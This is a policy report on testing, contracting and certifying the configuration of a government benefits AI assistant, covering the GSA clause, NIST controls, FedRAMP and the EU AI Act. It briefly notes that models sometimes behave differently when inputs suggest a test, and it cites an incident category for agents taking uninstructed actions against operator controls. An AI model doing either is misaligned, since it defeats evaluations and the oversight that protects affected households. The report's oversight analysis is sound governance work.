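The agency needs a baseline record of how the accepted configuration performed and a schedule for repeating the test. It may have to design the schedule itself. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small standards group, criticises the draft for treating evaluation as a single event and not discussing how often to repeat it or what should trigger a repeat. The obvious triggers are a new model version, a changed default, an edited system prompt, a new tool and a move to another host. Because some changes are unannounced, the agency also needs to repeat the test at fixed intervals.

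A weekly check can be small if it looks for large rises in failures and for changes in reasoning-token use. Fifty cases will not reveal a rise in failures from 2% to 4%, but they have a fair chance of catching a rise from 2% to 20%, which a broken tool connection might cause. Reasoning-token counts are a more sensitive signal because every case produces one, whether or not it fails. If the assistant used 2,000 reasoning tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000, about 250 cases in each period would be enough to detect a 25% fall in that average. Under adaptive effort, the count for any single case means little, but a shift in the average on identical cases suggests that somebody has changed a default, an instruction or the model. The shift does not prove that the answers got worse, because a newer model may need fewer tokens.

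The agency could run the full test of 1,140 cases every three months and after every known trigger. Testing more often produces more false alarms. At the 5% level, twelve independent monthly tests would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed. The agency should therefore respond to a first alarm by repeating the test on new cases, and raise a dispute with the vendor only if the repeat test also gives an alarm.

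If the integrator sees the test cases, it may tune the assistant to them, perhaps without meaning to. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of cases for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. Under that rule, an agency that wanted 1,140 cases for the final result would need 3,800 to 5,700 in total. The network adds that the number of cases matters more than the percentages, so the agency could give the integrator a few hundred and keep 1,140 to itself. The cases should look like ordinary work, because models sometimes behave differently when the input suggests a test.

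Answer keys also go out of date. If the income limit rises in January, an assistant that applies the new limit will fail a test written under the old one, and the agency could mistake a correct update for a decline in performance. Errors in the answer key cause similar problems. The Princeton researchers found errors in a widely used customer-service test, and when they removed the faulty tasks, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

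When a second alarm confirms a decline, the quickest way to find the cause is to run the old and new configurations on the same cases, then change one setting at a time, as Anthropic did with its system prompt. Once the old version is no longer available, the agency has to rely on what it saved. The International Network recommends keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs, along with the version, provider and settings, because averages alone are not enough. With those logs, the agency could see, for example, that the new failures all involved households paid every two weeks, and send those cases to a person until the integrator had fixed the problem.

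## US federal contract rules for language models

An agency that wants to test its assistant every three months, or to be told about a lowered default, needs a contract that gives it those rights. Since 19 October 2026, a standard clause has given some of these rights to US agencies that buy language models through the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the federal government's shared purchasing. If the benefits agency is federal and orders its assistant this way, it is allowed to test the assistant as its caseworkers use it, and the integrator must report changes that make the answers worse. But if the integrator cuts reasoning effort and nobody measures the effect, the agency might never find out.

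### What the budget office makes agencies ask for

The clause is based on three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memoranda bind agencies but not vendors. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, M-25-22 covers how they buy it, and M-26-04, from December 2025, covers large language models.

M-25-21 requires agencies to complete AI impact assessments. GSA's first draft of the clause would have required contractors to provide, on request, the information an agency needed for its assessment. It also defined an American AI system as one developed and produced in the United States, a definition taken from M-25-22.

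M-26-04 has the most specific list of documents. It follows an executive order of July 2025 under which agencies may buy only models that meet "unbiased AI principles". According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), agencies must request at least these from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, usually written by the model's developer
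- model, system or data cards, which summarise training, known risks and benchmark scores
- resources for end users, such as tutorials and developer guides

These documents help, but they mostly describe the developer's product. A developer guide lists the effort levels a model accepts, and a model card may give scores at several of them. Neither can include the level the integrator later chose for the benefits assistant, the assistant's system prompt or the list of tools it can run without approval. An agency that collected only this minimum would have very little information about the configuration it bought.

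### From the March draft to the October clause

The GSA clause, 552.239-7001 in GSA's acquisition regulation, goes further because it binds the contractor directly. It has had three versions in 2026.

GSA released the first draft of its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in March. The draft covered all AI capabilities and banned foreign AI systems outright. It also barred systems from refusing government requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. This rule would have overridden some of the safeguards in a system's configuration.

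In June GSA published a second draft, limited to large language models, and asked for comments before deciding whether to issue a deviation, a formal rule or both. This version dropped the ban on refusals and narrowed the government's licence to the purposes of the contract, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. It also replaced the ban on foreign systems with criteria, including whether a US company under US jurisdiction develops and runs the model and whether any foreign government can compel disclosure of government data (Holland & Knight, 2026). PilieroMazza, a law firm for government contractors, called the remaining obligations "far more detailed and enforceable" for the firms still covered.

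GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, an approved departure from its published regulations for a whole group of contracts. Under an earlier version of the governing memo, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA's contracting staff must follow the deviation instead of the codified regulation until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. The wording could change again because formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

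The clause does not automatically apply to contracts already signed. Contracting officers may add a GSAR change to those contracts "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the contractor gets something of value in return. An agency that bought its assistant in August 2026 therefore has to negotiate to add the clause.

According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause covers purchases of language models, chatbots, agentic systems and similar products if the language model is a material feature and government data passes through it. The benefits assistant is clearly covered. The clause does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its own internal systems.

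The March draft never came into force. It is still useful for comparison, because it shows which duties GSA weakened.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate steps | The system must summarise them | The contractor must provide a summary of those the system performs and records |
| Replacing a model | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days' access to a major new version, 15 to a minor one | The same periods, also on reasonable efforts |
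| A provider retires its model | No separate rule | The contractor must pass on the notice within five business days |
| Worse performance | Notice within seven days of identifying it | Notice within seven days of identifying it |
| The government's own tests | The contractor must provide tools for them | The contractor must make best efforts to provide tools |
| Suspending use | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |

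### Traces and logs

The March draft applied its transparency duty to any system with "reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes". Such a system had to summarise its steps from input to output, including its "decision points", and explain why a router chose each model. It also had to link to its sources and quote the relevant passages.

With a reasoning model, the integrator would have had to pass on the developer's trace summary or ask the assistant to explain its answer afterwards, and either account might leave out what drove the answer. The draft contained no warning about this.

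The final clause is more modest. According to Law Zava, paragraph (f) requires a summary of recorded intermediate actions, routing decisions, retrieval sources and human-reviewer access. The contractor must provide it through a documented interface with an audit trail for administrators. The clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

This rule is better than the one it replaced because the record it requires is closer to an action log than to a trace. In the appeal by the mother and two children, a good summary would list the wage query and the manual page that revealed the assistant's mistakes. If the integrator used a router, the summary would also show which model answered.

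The duty covers these functions only to the extent that the system performs and records them, which is a weakness. An integrator that logs only the final answer has almost nothing to hand over compared with one that logs each tool call with its inputs and results. If a required capability does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the clause accepts best efforts to develop it and some interim means. Law Zava advises pulling one summary during the pilot and checking what is missing. For the benefits office, the pilot should include a file that requires the assistant to query two people's wages.

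The agency may also have trouble getting reasoning-token counts, the easiest sign of a changed effort level to check. The March draft gave the government ownership of the system's output, including logs, but excluded technical data such as token counts and processing times when they revealed nothing about government use. Companies then asked GSA to exclude logs and metadata more broadly, according to Alston & Bird's summary of the comments. Wiley reports that the final definition excludes "technical system-level generated information" and third parties' proprietary data. Token counts probably fall under the first exclusion, and a developer might try to place its raw traces under the second. An agency that wants the counts should request them explicitly in its order.

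### Notice of a new model

For a major version change, the clause gives the agency 30 days to try the successor model. For the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, adapting the assistant's instructions and checking 1,140 cases would take about five weeks, so the agency would have to add reviewers or accept a smaller test.

For a minor version, 15 calendar days contain at most 11 working days, so two full-time reviewers could put in at most 176 of the 190 hours the full test needs. The distinction between major and minor versions therefore matters, but the March draft defined neither term. Judging by the version numbers, the step from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 looks minor, yet it lowered the default effort from high to medium. The parties should define a major version in the order and specify when the window opens. Both periods depend on the contractor's "reasonable efforts", so Law Zava does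 not read them as a guarantee.

If an outside developer controls a model's retirement, the contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor model as soon as it is available. Anthropic sent its Sonnet 4.5 notice on 30 September. A contractor that received it that day would have had until 7 October to tell the agency, leaving 54 of the original 61 days before retirement.

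The duty to report worse performance has a different deadline. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the final wording, which covers a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The contractor must report the change within seven days of identifying it. The notice must state the purpose of the change, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found.

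Seven days can be too long to wait for notice of a change to the assistant's tools. If the integrator removed the approval step for letters, which the agency could reasonably call a weakening of behavioural constraints, the assistant could send 100 unapproved letters a day, or 500 over five working days, before the notice was due. The agency needs a rule against making that kind of change without permission.

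### Tests of the system in use

Under paragraph (j), the government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users. This is the strongest provision for anyone concerned with settings, because a developer's score at max effort cannot substitute for a test of the assistant at medium effort with the integrator's prompt and tools. This right would also have let an agency look for problems like those in Claude Code, which tests through Anthropic's API would not have detected.

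The agency still has to choose which effort levels to test. If the assistant can send letters, the agency should also ask for a copy connected to dummy services, because its right to test covers the production system, where a test could send real letters.

The software trade group BSA objected to the government's choice of benchmarks and asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods in place of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". Contractors cannot prepare for a standard they have not seen. In an accuracy test, though, keeping the cases secret prevents the integrator from tuning the assistant to them. GSA could publish its scoring rules and the kinds of cases it uses while keeping the cases themselves private.

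The clause also gives these tests a broad scope, covering bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. The last item could include tests of benefits decisions. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that the phrase about ideology could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). A vendor could be suspended over a test score whose meaning depends on which administration is in office.

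### Are effort and tool permissions named?

The March draft mentions neither. Its closest provision requires the contractor to supply, on request, existing commercial documentation of the system's decision-making, logic and "operational parameters". Reasoning effort is an operational parameter in the ordinary sense, so an agency could have asked about it. But that documentation would probably have been the developer's general guide, which would not show the value the integrator sends with each request.

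That draft covered tool permissions slightly better. It required a means of human oversight and intervention, which could support an approval step, and a summary of agentic processes. It did not require a list of the actions an assistant may take, or specify which of them need a person's consent.

The final clause, as reported, gives contractors two general duties concerning model configuration. According to Wiley, they must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed. They must also use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Neither duty sets an effort level or an approval rule. Contracting officers should check the official text in GSA's memo RGO-2026-01 for both settings before relying on the clause, and should write the agreed values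 into the order whatever they find.

The rules on foreign control also affect the list of models a router may choose from. Prime contractors need not pass those rules down for fully open models, whose code, training data and weights are all public, but this exception does not cover models with only their weights public. An integrator that uses Microsoft's router should therefore check the DeepSeek models on the router's list before serving a federal customer.

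### An integrator lowers the default effort

Suppose the integrator has a fixed-price contract for the benefits assistant. In November it lowers the default effort from high to low but keeps the same model, so the model name on the invoice does not change. Average reasoning falls from 12,000 to 2,000 tokens per case, which saves the integrator $25,000 a year at the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens.

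Suppose also that wrong recommendations rise from 2% to 4%, or 20 more a day on 1,000 daily cases. If each correction takes $50 of staff time, the agency spends an extra $1,000 a day, or $250,000 a year, and some households lose payments they were owed. The integrator keeps the saving and bears none of this cost unless the contract requires it to.

| Duty in the final clause | Does the lower effort trigger it? |
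|---|---|
| Access to a successor model | No, because the integrator has not replaced the model |
| Summary of recorded actions | The duty continues, but the summary may not include the effort value |
| Notice of worse performance | Yes, once the integrator identifies a material decline |
| Reasonable efforts to configure for accuracy | Arguably, since the integrator chose the setting to save money |
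| Tools for the government's own tests | The agency can use them at its own initiative |

Most of the dispute would be about the word "identifying". The agency could argue that the integrator knew of the change when it made it, and that anyone in the industry knows low effort can reduce accuracy. The integrator could reply that it had identified a change but no decline, because it had run no test. On the reported wording, the integrator has the easier argument, since it has to identify the decline as well as the change. This gives contractors a reason not to test. The notice must describe an evaluation, but that duty begins only when a notice is due.

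The agency could also rely on the accuracy duty. An integrator that lowered the effort setting purely to save money, without testing the result, would struggle to show that it made reasonable efforts to configure the model for accuracy. It could defend itself by pointing out that the highest setting is not always the most accurate and that Anthropic ships Opus 5.5 with medium effort as the default. The duty's wording also replaced a rule about political bias, so a tribunal might hesitate to read it as a general promise of quality.

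If nobody measures the loss, the agency probably gets no notice and has no evidence of a breach. GSA was aware of the general problem and, according to Alston & Bird, issued the June draft with a question to the public about covert changes to models.

The agency's best response is to use its testing right and send the integrator the results. Once the integrator has a report showing that errors have doubled on 1,140 cases, it can hardly deny that it has identified a decline, and the seven-day period begins. It would then also have to report any material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. With a full test every three months, up to 1,250 extra wrong recommendations could pass before the agency noticed. A weekly check of reasoning tokens would reveal a fall from 12,000 to 2,000 after about 100 extra wrong recommendations, if the integrator supplied the counts.

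The agency could then suspend the assistant at any time, but its caseworkers would have to handle 1,000 cases a day without it. Restoring the old setting would be a far better remedy, and the integrator could do it in minutes. If the order named high effort as the accepted default, the agency could demand this without first proving a loss of accuracy.

### What contractors could and could not control

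Contractors mainly objected that GSA would hold them accountable for models they neither build nor can inspect. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), filed by an association of firms that sell commercial products to the government, argued that most contractors only integrate or use these models and cannot compel a developer to disclose the intermediate steps. BSA similarly wanted the clause to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility.

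The complaint is valid for raw traces and retired models, since the integrator controls neither. GSA made concessions on both points by limiting the summary to what the system records and adding the separate rule for upstream retirements.

GSA also changed which firms receive duties through flowdown, in which a prime contractor passes contract terms to its subcontractors. The June draft assigned duties by four roles: developer, service provider, system integrator and system operator. The final clause drops those definitions and assigns duties based on whether a firm handles government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had asked for this, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

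For the benefits assistant, the effect depends on where the model runs. If the integrator sends case files to a developer's API, the developer handles government data, and the duties should flow down to it and to any cloud host in between. If the integrator runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the company that trained the model never receives the files, so the duties don't apply to it. The integrator alone then answers for how the model performs, but it also has the full trace and controls every setting.

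The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. It must now use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors and must document what it did. Will presents this as more demanding than the "due diligence" in the June draft. A small integrator may find it less demanding, because it can more easily promise to try hard than guarantee that a much larger developer will accept the government's terms.

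GSA also capped the contractor's liability for the cost of shutting the system down at 25% of an order's value if the government ends that order for cause. On a $400,000 order for the benefits assistant, the cap would be $100,000, less than half of the yearly loss from the lowered effort setting in the example.

Some contractors are still unhappy with the final terms. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, acknowledged many improvements but said several areas could still keep companies out of the public sector. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had pressed GSA over political interference, called the terms a significant improvement.

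The argument about control is much weaker for settings the integrator chooses, such as the effort value and the approval rules. The integrator can record those choices and tell the agency before changing them without the developer's cooperation. GSA could require both in the coming rulemaking without reopening the dispute over what happens inside the model.

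## Security standards and certifications

Under the GSA clause, the benefits agency learns of a lower effort setting only after the integrator finds that it has made the answers worse. Security standards can help earlier because they require someone to approve a change before it takes effect. They work well against unapproved changes, but much less well against an approved setting that turns out to be unsafe. Certificates are also limited because most cover an organisation or a cloud service, not the assistant as caseworkers use it.

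### How a security control works

A security control is a safeguard that an organisation puts in place and an assessor can check. The main US catalogue of controls is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. Federal agencies must choose controls from it for their systems. State agencies use it only if they choose to, or if a state rule or contract requires it. NIST describes the controls as "flexible and customizable", and many have blanks for the agency to fill in, such as how long it keeps records of changes.

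Five of the controls work together to manage settings. CM-2 requires the agency to keep a baseline configuration, an agreed description of the system. CM-6 adds the individual settings, any approved exceptions and a duty to monitor changes (myctrl.tools' *CM-6 Configuration Settings*). CM-5 limits who can make changes, and CM-4 calls for an analysis of a change's security and privacy effects before it is implemented (CSF Tools' *CM*). CM-3 requires the agency to decide which kinds of change need approval, review each proposal and record the decision (CSF Tools' *CM-3*). The agency could apply these controls to the benefits assistant as follows.

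| Step | Reasoning effort | Trace storage | Tool permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the baseline (CM-2, CM-6) | High for eligibility questions | Summaries kept for 180 days, open to investigators only | Read the open case file; send letters after approval |
| Restrict who may change it (CM-5) | Two named engineers at the integrator | The agency's records officer | The agency's security officer |
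| Review changes (CM-3, CM-4) | Run the 1,140 test cases again | Check privacy rules and appeal deadlines | Test against a dummy letter service |
| Monitor (CM-6) | Compare the live value with the baseline every hour | Count missing summaries and check deletions | Compare the live permissions with the baseline every hour |

If the agency leaves reasoning effort off its list of controlled changes, the integrator can alter it freely and still comply with CM-3. NIST's standard set of controls for low-impact systems omits CM-3, so the control applies by default only if the agency first recognises that an assistant involved in stopping benefits can do serious harm.

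### A change nobody approved, and one somebody did

An engineer at the integrator might lower effort from high to low to cut costs without telling anyone. If the integrator has applied CM-5, her account probably lacks permission and the change fails. If she does have permission, the hourly comparison detects the mismatch. The assistant handles about 125 cases an hour, so a rise in errors from 2% to 4% would produce two or three extra wrong recommendations before the alert. If the only check were a full test every three months, there could be as many as 1,250. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* confirms that change control covers unauthorised changes to settings as well as planned ones.

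The comparison can detect only changes in what the integrator records. It will miss a lowered default if the integrator's software sends no effort value. It will also miss a change in what an effort level means if the label stays the same. The baseline has to include the system prompt as well, because the prompt can reduce reasoning without changing the effort value.

Now suppose the integrator first asks for approval to lower effort and save $25,000 a year. The agency's change board looks for security and privacy effects, as CM-3 and CM-4 require, and finds none, because the assistant will read the same files through the same accounts. The board approves the request and updates the baseline to "low". Monitoring then correctly confirms that the assistant is running at low effort, but the assistant makes 20 more wrong recommendations a day. An assessor would find every control in order. The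 board could have asked for an accuracy test, but the controls did not require one.

CM-6 calls for settings in "the most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements", which seems to offer some protection. The rule is useful for tool permissions, where it would favour an assistant that reads one file over one that searches them all. It is ambiguous for trace storage, because deleting summaries after a week restricts who can see a household's data but also destroys evidence the household may need on appeal. It has no clear meaning for reasoning effort, because a low setting allows less reasoning but makes some models less safe and others safer.

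Rules for reporting incidents have a similar gap. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal incident rules do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined a new kind of incident, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. Even this definition would probably not cover the assistant sending 100 mistaken letters that it had permission to send.

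### NIST's control overlays for AI

A control overlay selects and adapts standard controls for one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can modify a control, add guidance and set values that the control leaves open. An overlay for assistants could therefore add reasoning effort to the settings that CM-6 covers and include an instruction for change boards to consider accuracy.

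In 2025, NIST began a series of control overlays called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The series was renamed COSIS after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists "configuration settings" among the components the overlays will address. Most of the series is still at the planning stage.

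| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper | Proposed uses of AI to cover | Published August 2025 |
| Annotated outline | Predictive AI | Discussion draft, January 2026 |
| IR 8605 and 8605A | Method; predictive AI | Public drafts planned by the end of June 2026; none on the project page of 20 October |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI, including assistants | Planned |
| IR 8605C | AI developers | Planned |
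| IR 8605D | Single agents and multiple agents | Planned |

The schedule has slipped at least once. NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In May 2026, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), staff were still drafting the method and the predictive volume. The outline schedules completion of the whole series for 2027, if resources allow.

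The benefits assistant will probably need volume B while it only reads files and answers questions, and volume D once it can send letters. The only overlay text to judge by so far is the January outline (NIST (2026)), whose examples are software that predicts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants. Its CM-2 guidance adds "model configuration artifacts" to the baseline. Its CM-4 guidance warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour and the accuracy of its outputs, and extends the impact analysis to cover that behaviour. A change board following this advice would have reason to test the assistant before approving a low effort setting.

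The outline puts this advice in the discussion sections of the two controls and does not change the wording of the controls themselves. It also applies the CM-2 text to the training and maintenance of a model but not to its deployment, which is when an integrator usually chooses an effort level. CM-3, CM-5 and CM-6 appear only in a list of controls that NIST may add later. The volumes on assistants and agents may differ, but NIST would have to go further in them than it does in this outline to cover the three settings properly.

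The Technology Policy Institute found that an overlay or profile written for agents was among the most repeated requests in the filings. NIST says the more than 500 responses will inform its agent overlay, volume D. To develop the overlay, staff also match attacks from a catalogue to controls. The January outline uses the catalogue's 2025 edition. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December, so the starting material for volume D is unfinished.

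NIST offers the overlays as a starting point, and organisations would not have to use even a finished one, so a buyer who wants an overlay to bind the integrator will have to put it in the contract.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has a second, more general project. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of security outcomes, such as "configuration management practices are established and applied". *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, or IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), explains what those outcomes involve for AI. It is a preliminary draft from December 2025.

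This draft comes closer to naming the three settings than the overlay outline does. It recommends that organisations track and version a system's "hyperparameters" as carefully as its software. The term usually refers to training choices, but the draft adds that AI's performance is closely linked to its configuration settings, and that organisations should track those settings when they add AI to a larger system. Its logging advice includes "inference time parameters", values that apply while the model is answering. Reasoning effort fits that description well. On tools, the draft recommends that organisations restrict, isolate or forbid the running of arbitrary code by agents in most applications, or require approval and monitoring.

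NIST received more than 1,400 comments and held three working sessions in April and May 2026. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on agents proposes measures that would suit the benefits office: an inventory of tools, limits on what an agent may do with them, approval for irreversible actions and periodic reviews of permissions. It also lists what to log, including prompts, retrieved content, tool calls and approvals, but the list omits reasoning traces.

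Another proposal is for an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components that a supplier would give its customers. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on usability suggests 15 minimum fields. They include the model version, hyperparameters, system prompts, outside AI services and test results, but do not specifically list reasoning effort, trace handling or tool permissions. One field would let an auditor confirm the deployed model's identity, for example by checking a digital fingerprint of its weights. The fingerprint would still match for the integrator that lowered reasoning effort, because the model had not changed.

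These are ideas for discussion, and NIST may drop them. It planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026 (NIST). In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". A vendor that advertises compliance with the profile today can only be referring to the preliminary draft.

### Why standards avoid naming settings

One reason to word standards generally is that specific wording can become outdated. Megas and colleagues leave "AI" undefined so that their document stays useful as the field changes. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the April session argues against ranking the profile's outcomes by priority, partly because a ranking "could date the Profile". Industry comments published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also asked for technology-neutral guidance, but warned that rarely updated frameworks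 will fall behind.

Effort levels are hard to specify in a standard because their labels change meaning between vendors and versions, and a fixed number of tokens conflicts with adaptive thinking. A standard could instead require a record of "any setting that controls how much the model reasons", which would still apply after a developer renamed or redefined its levels.

The argument is weaker for reasoning traces. Developers have changed the form of the reasoning they supply, but a records officer still needs to know what reasoning text the agency receives, who may read it, and when it is deleted.

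A standard that named read access, write access and approval rules for tools would be unlikely to look dated in five years. Security engineers were giving software the fewest permissions it needed long before language models existed, and NIST's proposals already discuss tool inventories and approvals in some detail.

The fear of going out of date is a good reason to omit particular values from a standard, but not to omit the settings themselves. SP 800-53 controls can already name a subject and leave a blank for the value. Similarly, some commenters on the profile asked for minimum standards for "configuration manifests" and "agent privilege policies". With general wording, two agencies could follow the same guidance and only one think to record reasoning effort.

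### ISO/IEC 42001, ETSI EN 304 223 and FedRAMP

An integrator's sales material may list these three names side by side, though they involve quite different assessments.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits it uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor checks that the system exists and operates within a stated scope, such as "AI products for public agencies". Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. The auditor may examine how the integrator approves changes to the effort setting and look at a few examples, but does not certify the level chosen. Under the standard, the organisation should repeat its risk assessment after significant changes. A new setting might therefore lead the integrator to repeat its own assessment,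 but would not by itself cause the certificate to be reviewed.

ETSI EN 304 223, from a European standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems themselves, from design to retirement. It grew out of a UK government code of practice. It covers limiting a system's permissions, logging changes to prompts and other model configuration, and treating a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests. An assessment could therefore be tied to a configuration, if the assessment report identifies one. It is debatable whether lowering reasoning effort from high to low counts as a "major" update. The document is a standard, not a certificate, and a vendor can declare that it conforms without any outside check, so the buyer has to ask who did the assessment and which version they assessed.

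FedRAMP, the US government's programme for reviewing cloud services, is the most closely tied to a configuration. In its traditional process, an independent assessor tests a service against controls from SP 800-53, within a documented boundary. The provider must then report on security regularly, undergo yearly assessments and follow set procedures for significant changes. A newer process, 20x, relies more on automated evidence.

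If the integrator runs the benefits assistant on an authorized cloud host, the authorization covers the host's service, and customers can choose any effort level the service offers. The integrator's own software, including its system prompt and letter tool, is outside the authorization boundary unless it has had its own review. The agency also has to make its own decision to use the system.

Suppose the integrator's product has passed all three assessments, and the integrator then makes three changes. The consequences depend largely on how the integrator and its assessors classify each change.

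| Change | ISO/IEC 42001 | ETSI EN 304 223 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort falls from high to low | New risk assessment only if the integrator considers the change significant | Entry in the change log | Ordinary change control |
| Summaries kept for a year instead of 180 days | Review of risks to the people affected | Review of how the system protects the stored data | Updated security documents, if the store is inside the boundary |
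| Letters go out without approval | New risk and impact assessments | Review of permissions, and new tests if the change counts as major | Possibly a significant change, with notice to customer agencies |

As with individual controls, a wider tool permission has an obvious security effect and is the most likely change to attract attention. The change in reasoning effort could do more harm to households but is the least likely to reopen a review.

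### What a buyer can infer from a certificate

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is decent evidence that the integrator has people responsible for AI risk and a process for reviewing changes. FedRAMP authorization is stronger evidence of ordinary cloud security, including access controls, monitoring and the handling of known software flaws. Both are worth having, because an integrator with no process for approving changes would struggle to keep any configuration stable, and a secure host protects case files whatever the model does with them.

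Neither shows that the assistant gets eligibility right, that its effort level suits the work, or that its traces will exist when a household appeals. The model developer's certificate shows even less about the integrator, which chooses the prompt, the tools and the effort level. The buyer should check the scope statement and the date before relying on a certificate, and should ask for the assessor's report if the scope appears to include the assistant.

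The age of the evidence is a particular problem for AI. In June NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating. Yearly audits are far less frequent than that. If the integrator lowered reasoning effort the day after its audit and errors doubled, the assistant could make 5,000 extra wrong recommendations over the 250 working days before the auditor returned. Even then, the auditor might not check the effort setting, because the audit only samples the integrator's processes.

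## AI laws in the European Union and the United States

Unlike certification, a law that covers an integrator's product is mandatory. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover companies that train very large models, so neither applies to the integrator that sells the benefits assistant. The EU's AI Act also covers model developers, but it has separate rules for finished systems with sensitive uses, including decisions about public benefits. Once those rules apply in December 2027, a new tool or even a new effort level could require the integrator to assess the assistant again.

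| Rules | What the duties attach to | Who carries them | Can a change of effort or tools alter them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | The model | Its developer | No |
| EU, models with systemic risk | A model above a training-compute threshold, or one the Commission designates | Its developer | Yes, if the change materially affects the model's risks |
| EU, high-risk systems | A system and its intended use | The integrator, and the agency as user | Yes, if the change is a "substantial modification" |
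| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A model above a higher threshold; for most duties, also the company's revenue | The model's developer | Only if the developer treats the change as a substantial modification of the model |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the AI system the EU AI Act's "main regulatory unit". This unit suits questions about settings because a system includes the prompt, tools and effort value that the integrator chose. The discussion of EU rules assumes that the benefits agency is in an EU country. The Act applies even if the model's developer is American, because it covers anyone who places a model on the EU market.

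### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

| Rules in the AI Act | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
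|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025; further bans on 2 December 2026 | In force |
| General-purpose models | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | In force |
| Disclosure of AI use and marking of generated content | August 2026; some older systems had until 2 December | In force |
| Listed high-risk uses, including benefits | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

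If the integrator first sells the assistant before 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin, the rules will apply only once its design undergoes "significant changes". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they have changed, so an assistant with a stable design could run for 32 months after the rules begin without meeting them.

The Omnibus does not specify whether an effort setting is part of a system's design. Choosing a different value from an existing menu is much harder to describe as a design change than adding a connection to the payment system, even if the new value doubles the error rate.

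### The threshold for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. Its developer must document it. If the model also poses "systemic risk", the developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Act presumes that a model falls into this stricter category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The count covers work meant to improve the model before release, such as initial training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. It therefore includes the training that teaches a model to reason, but not the reasoning the model later does for a customer, so moving the assistant from low effort to max doesn't change the count.

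Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a firm that modifies someone else's model may become its provider. The guidelines suggest a threshold for this: the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. Choosing an effort level or adding a tool involves no training, so it does not make an integrator the model's provider.

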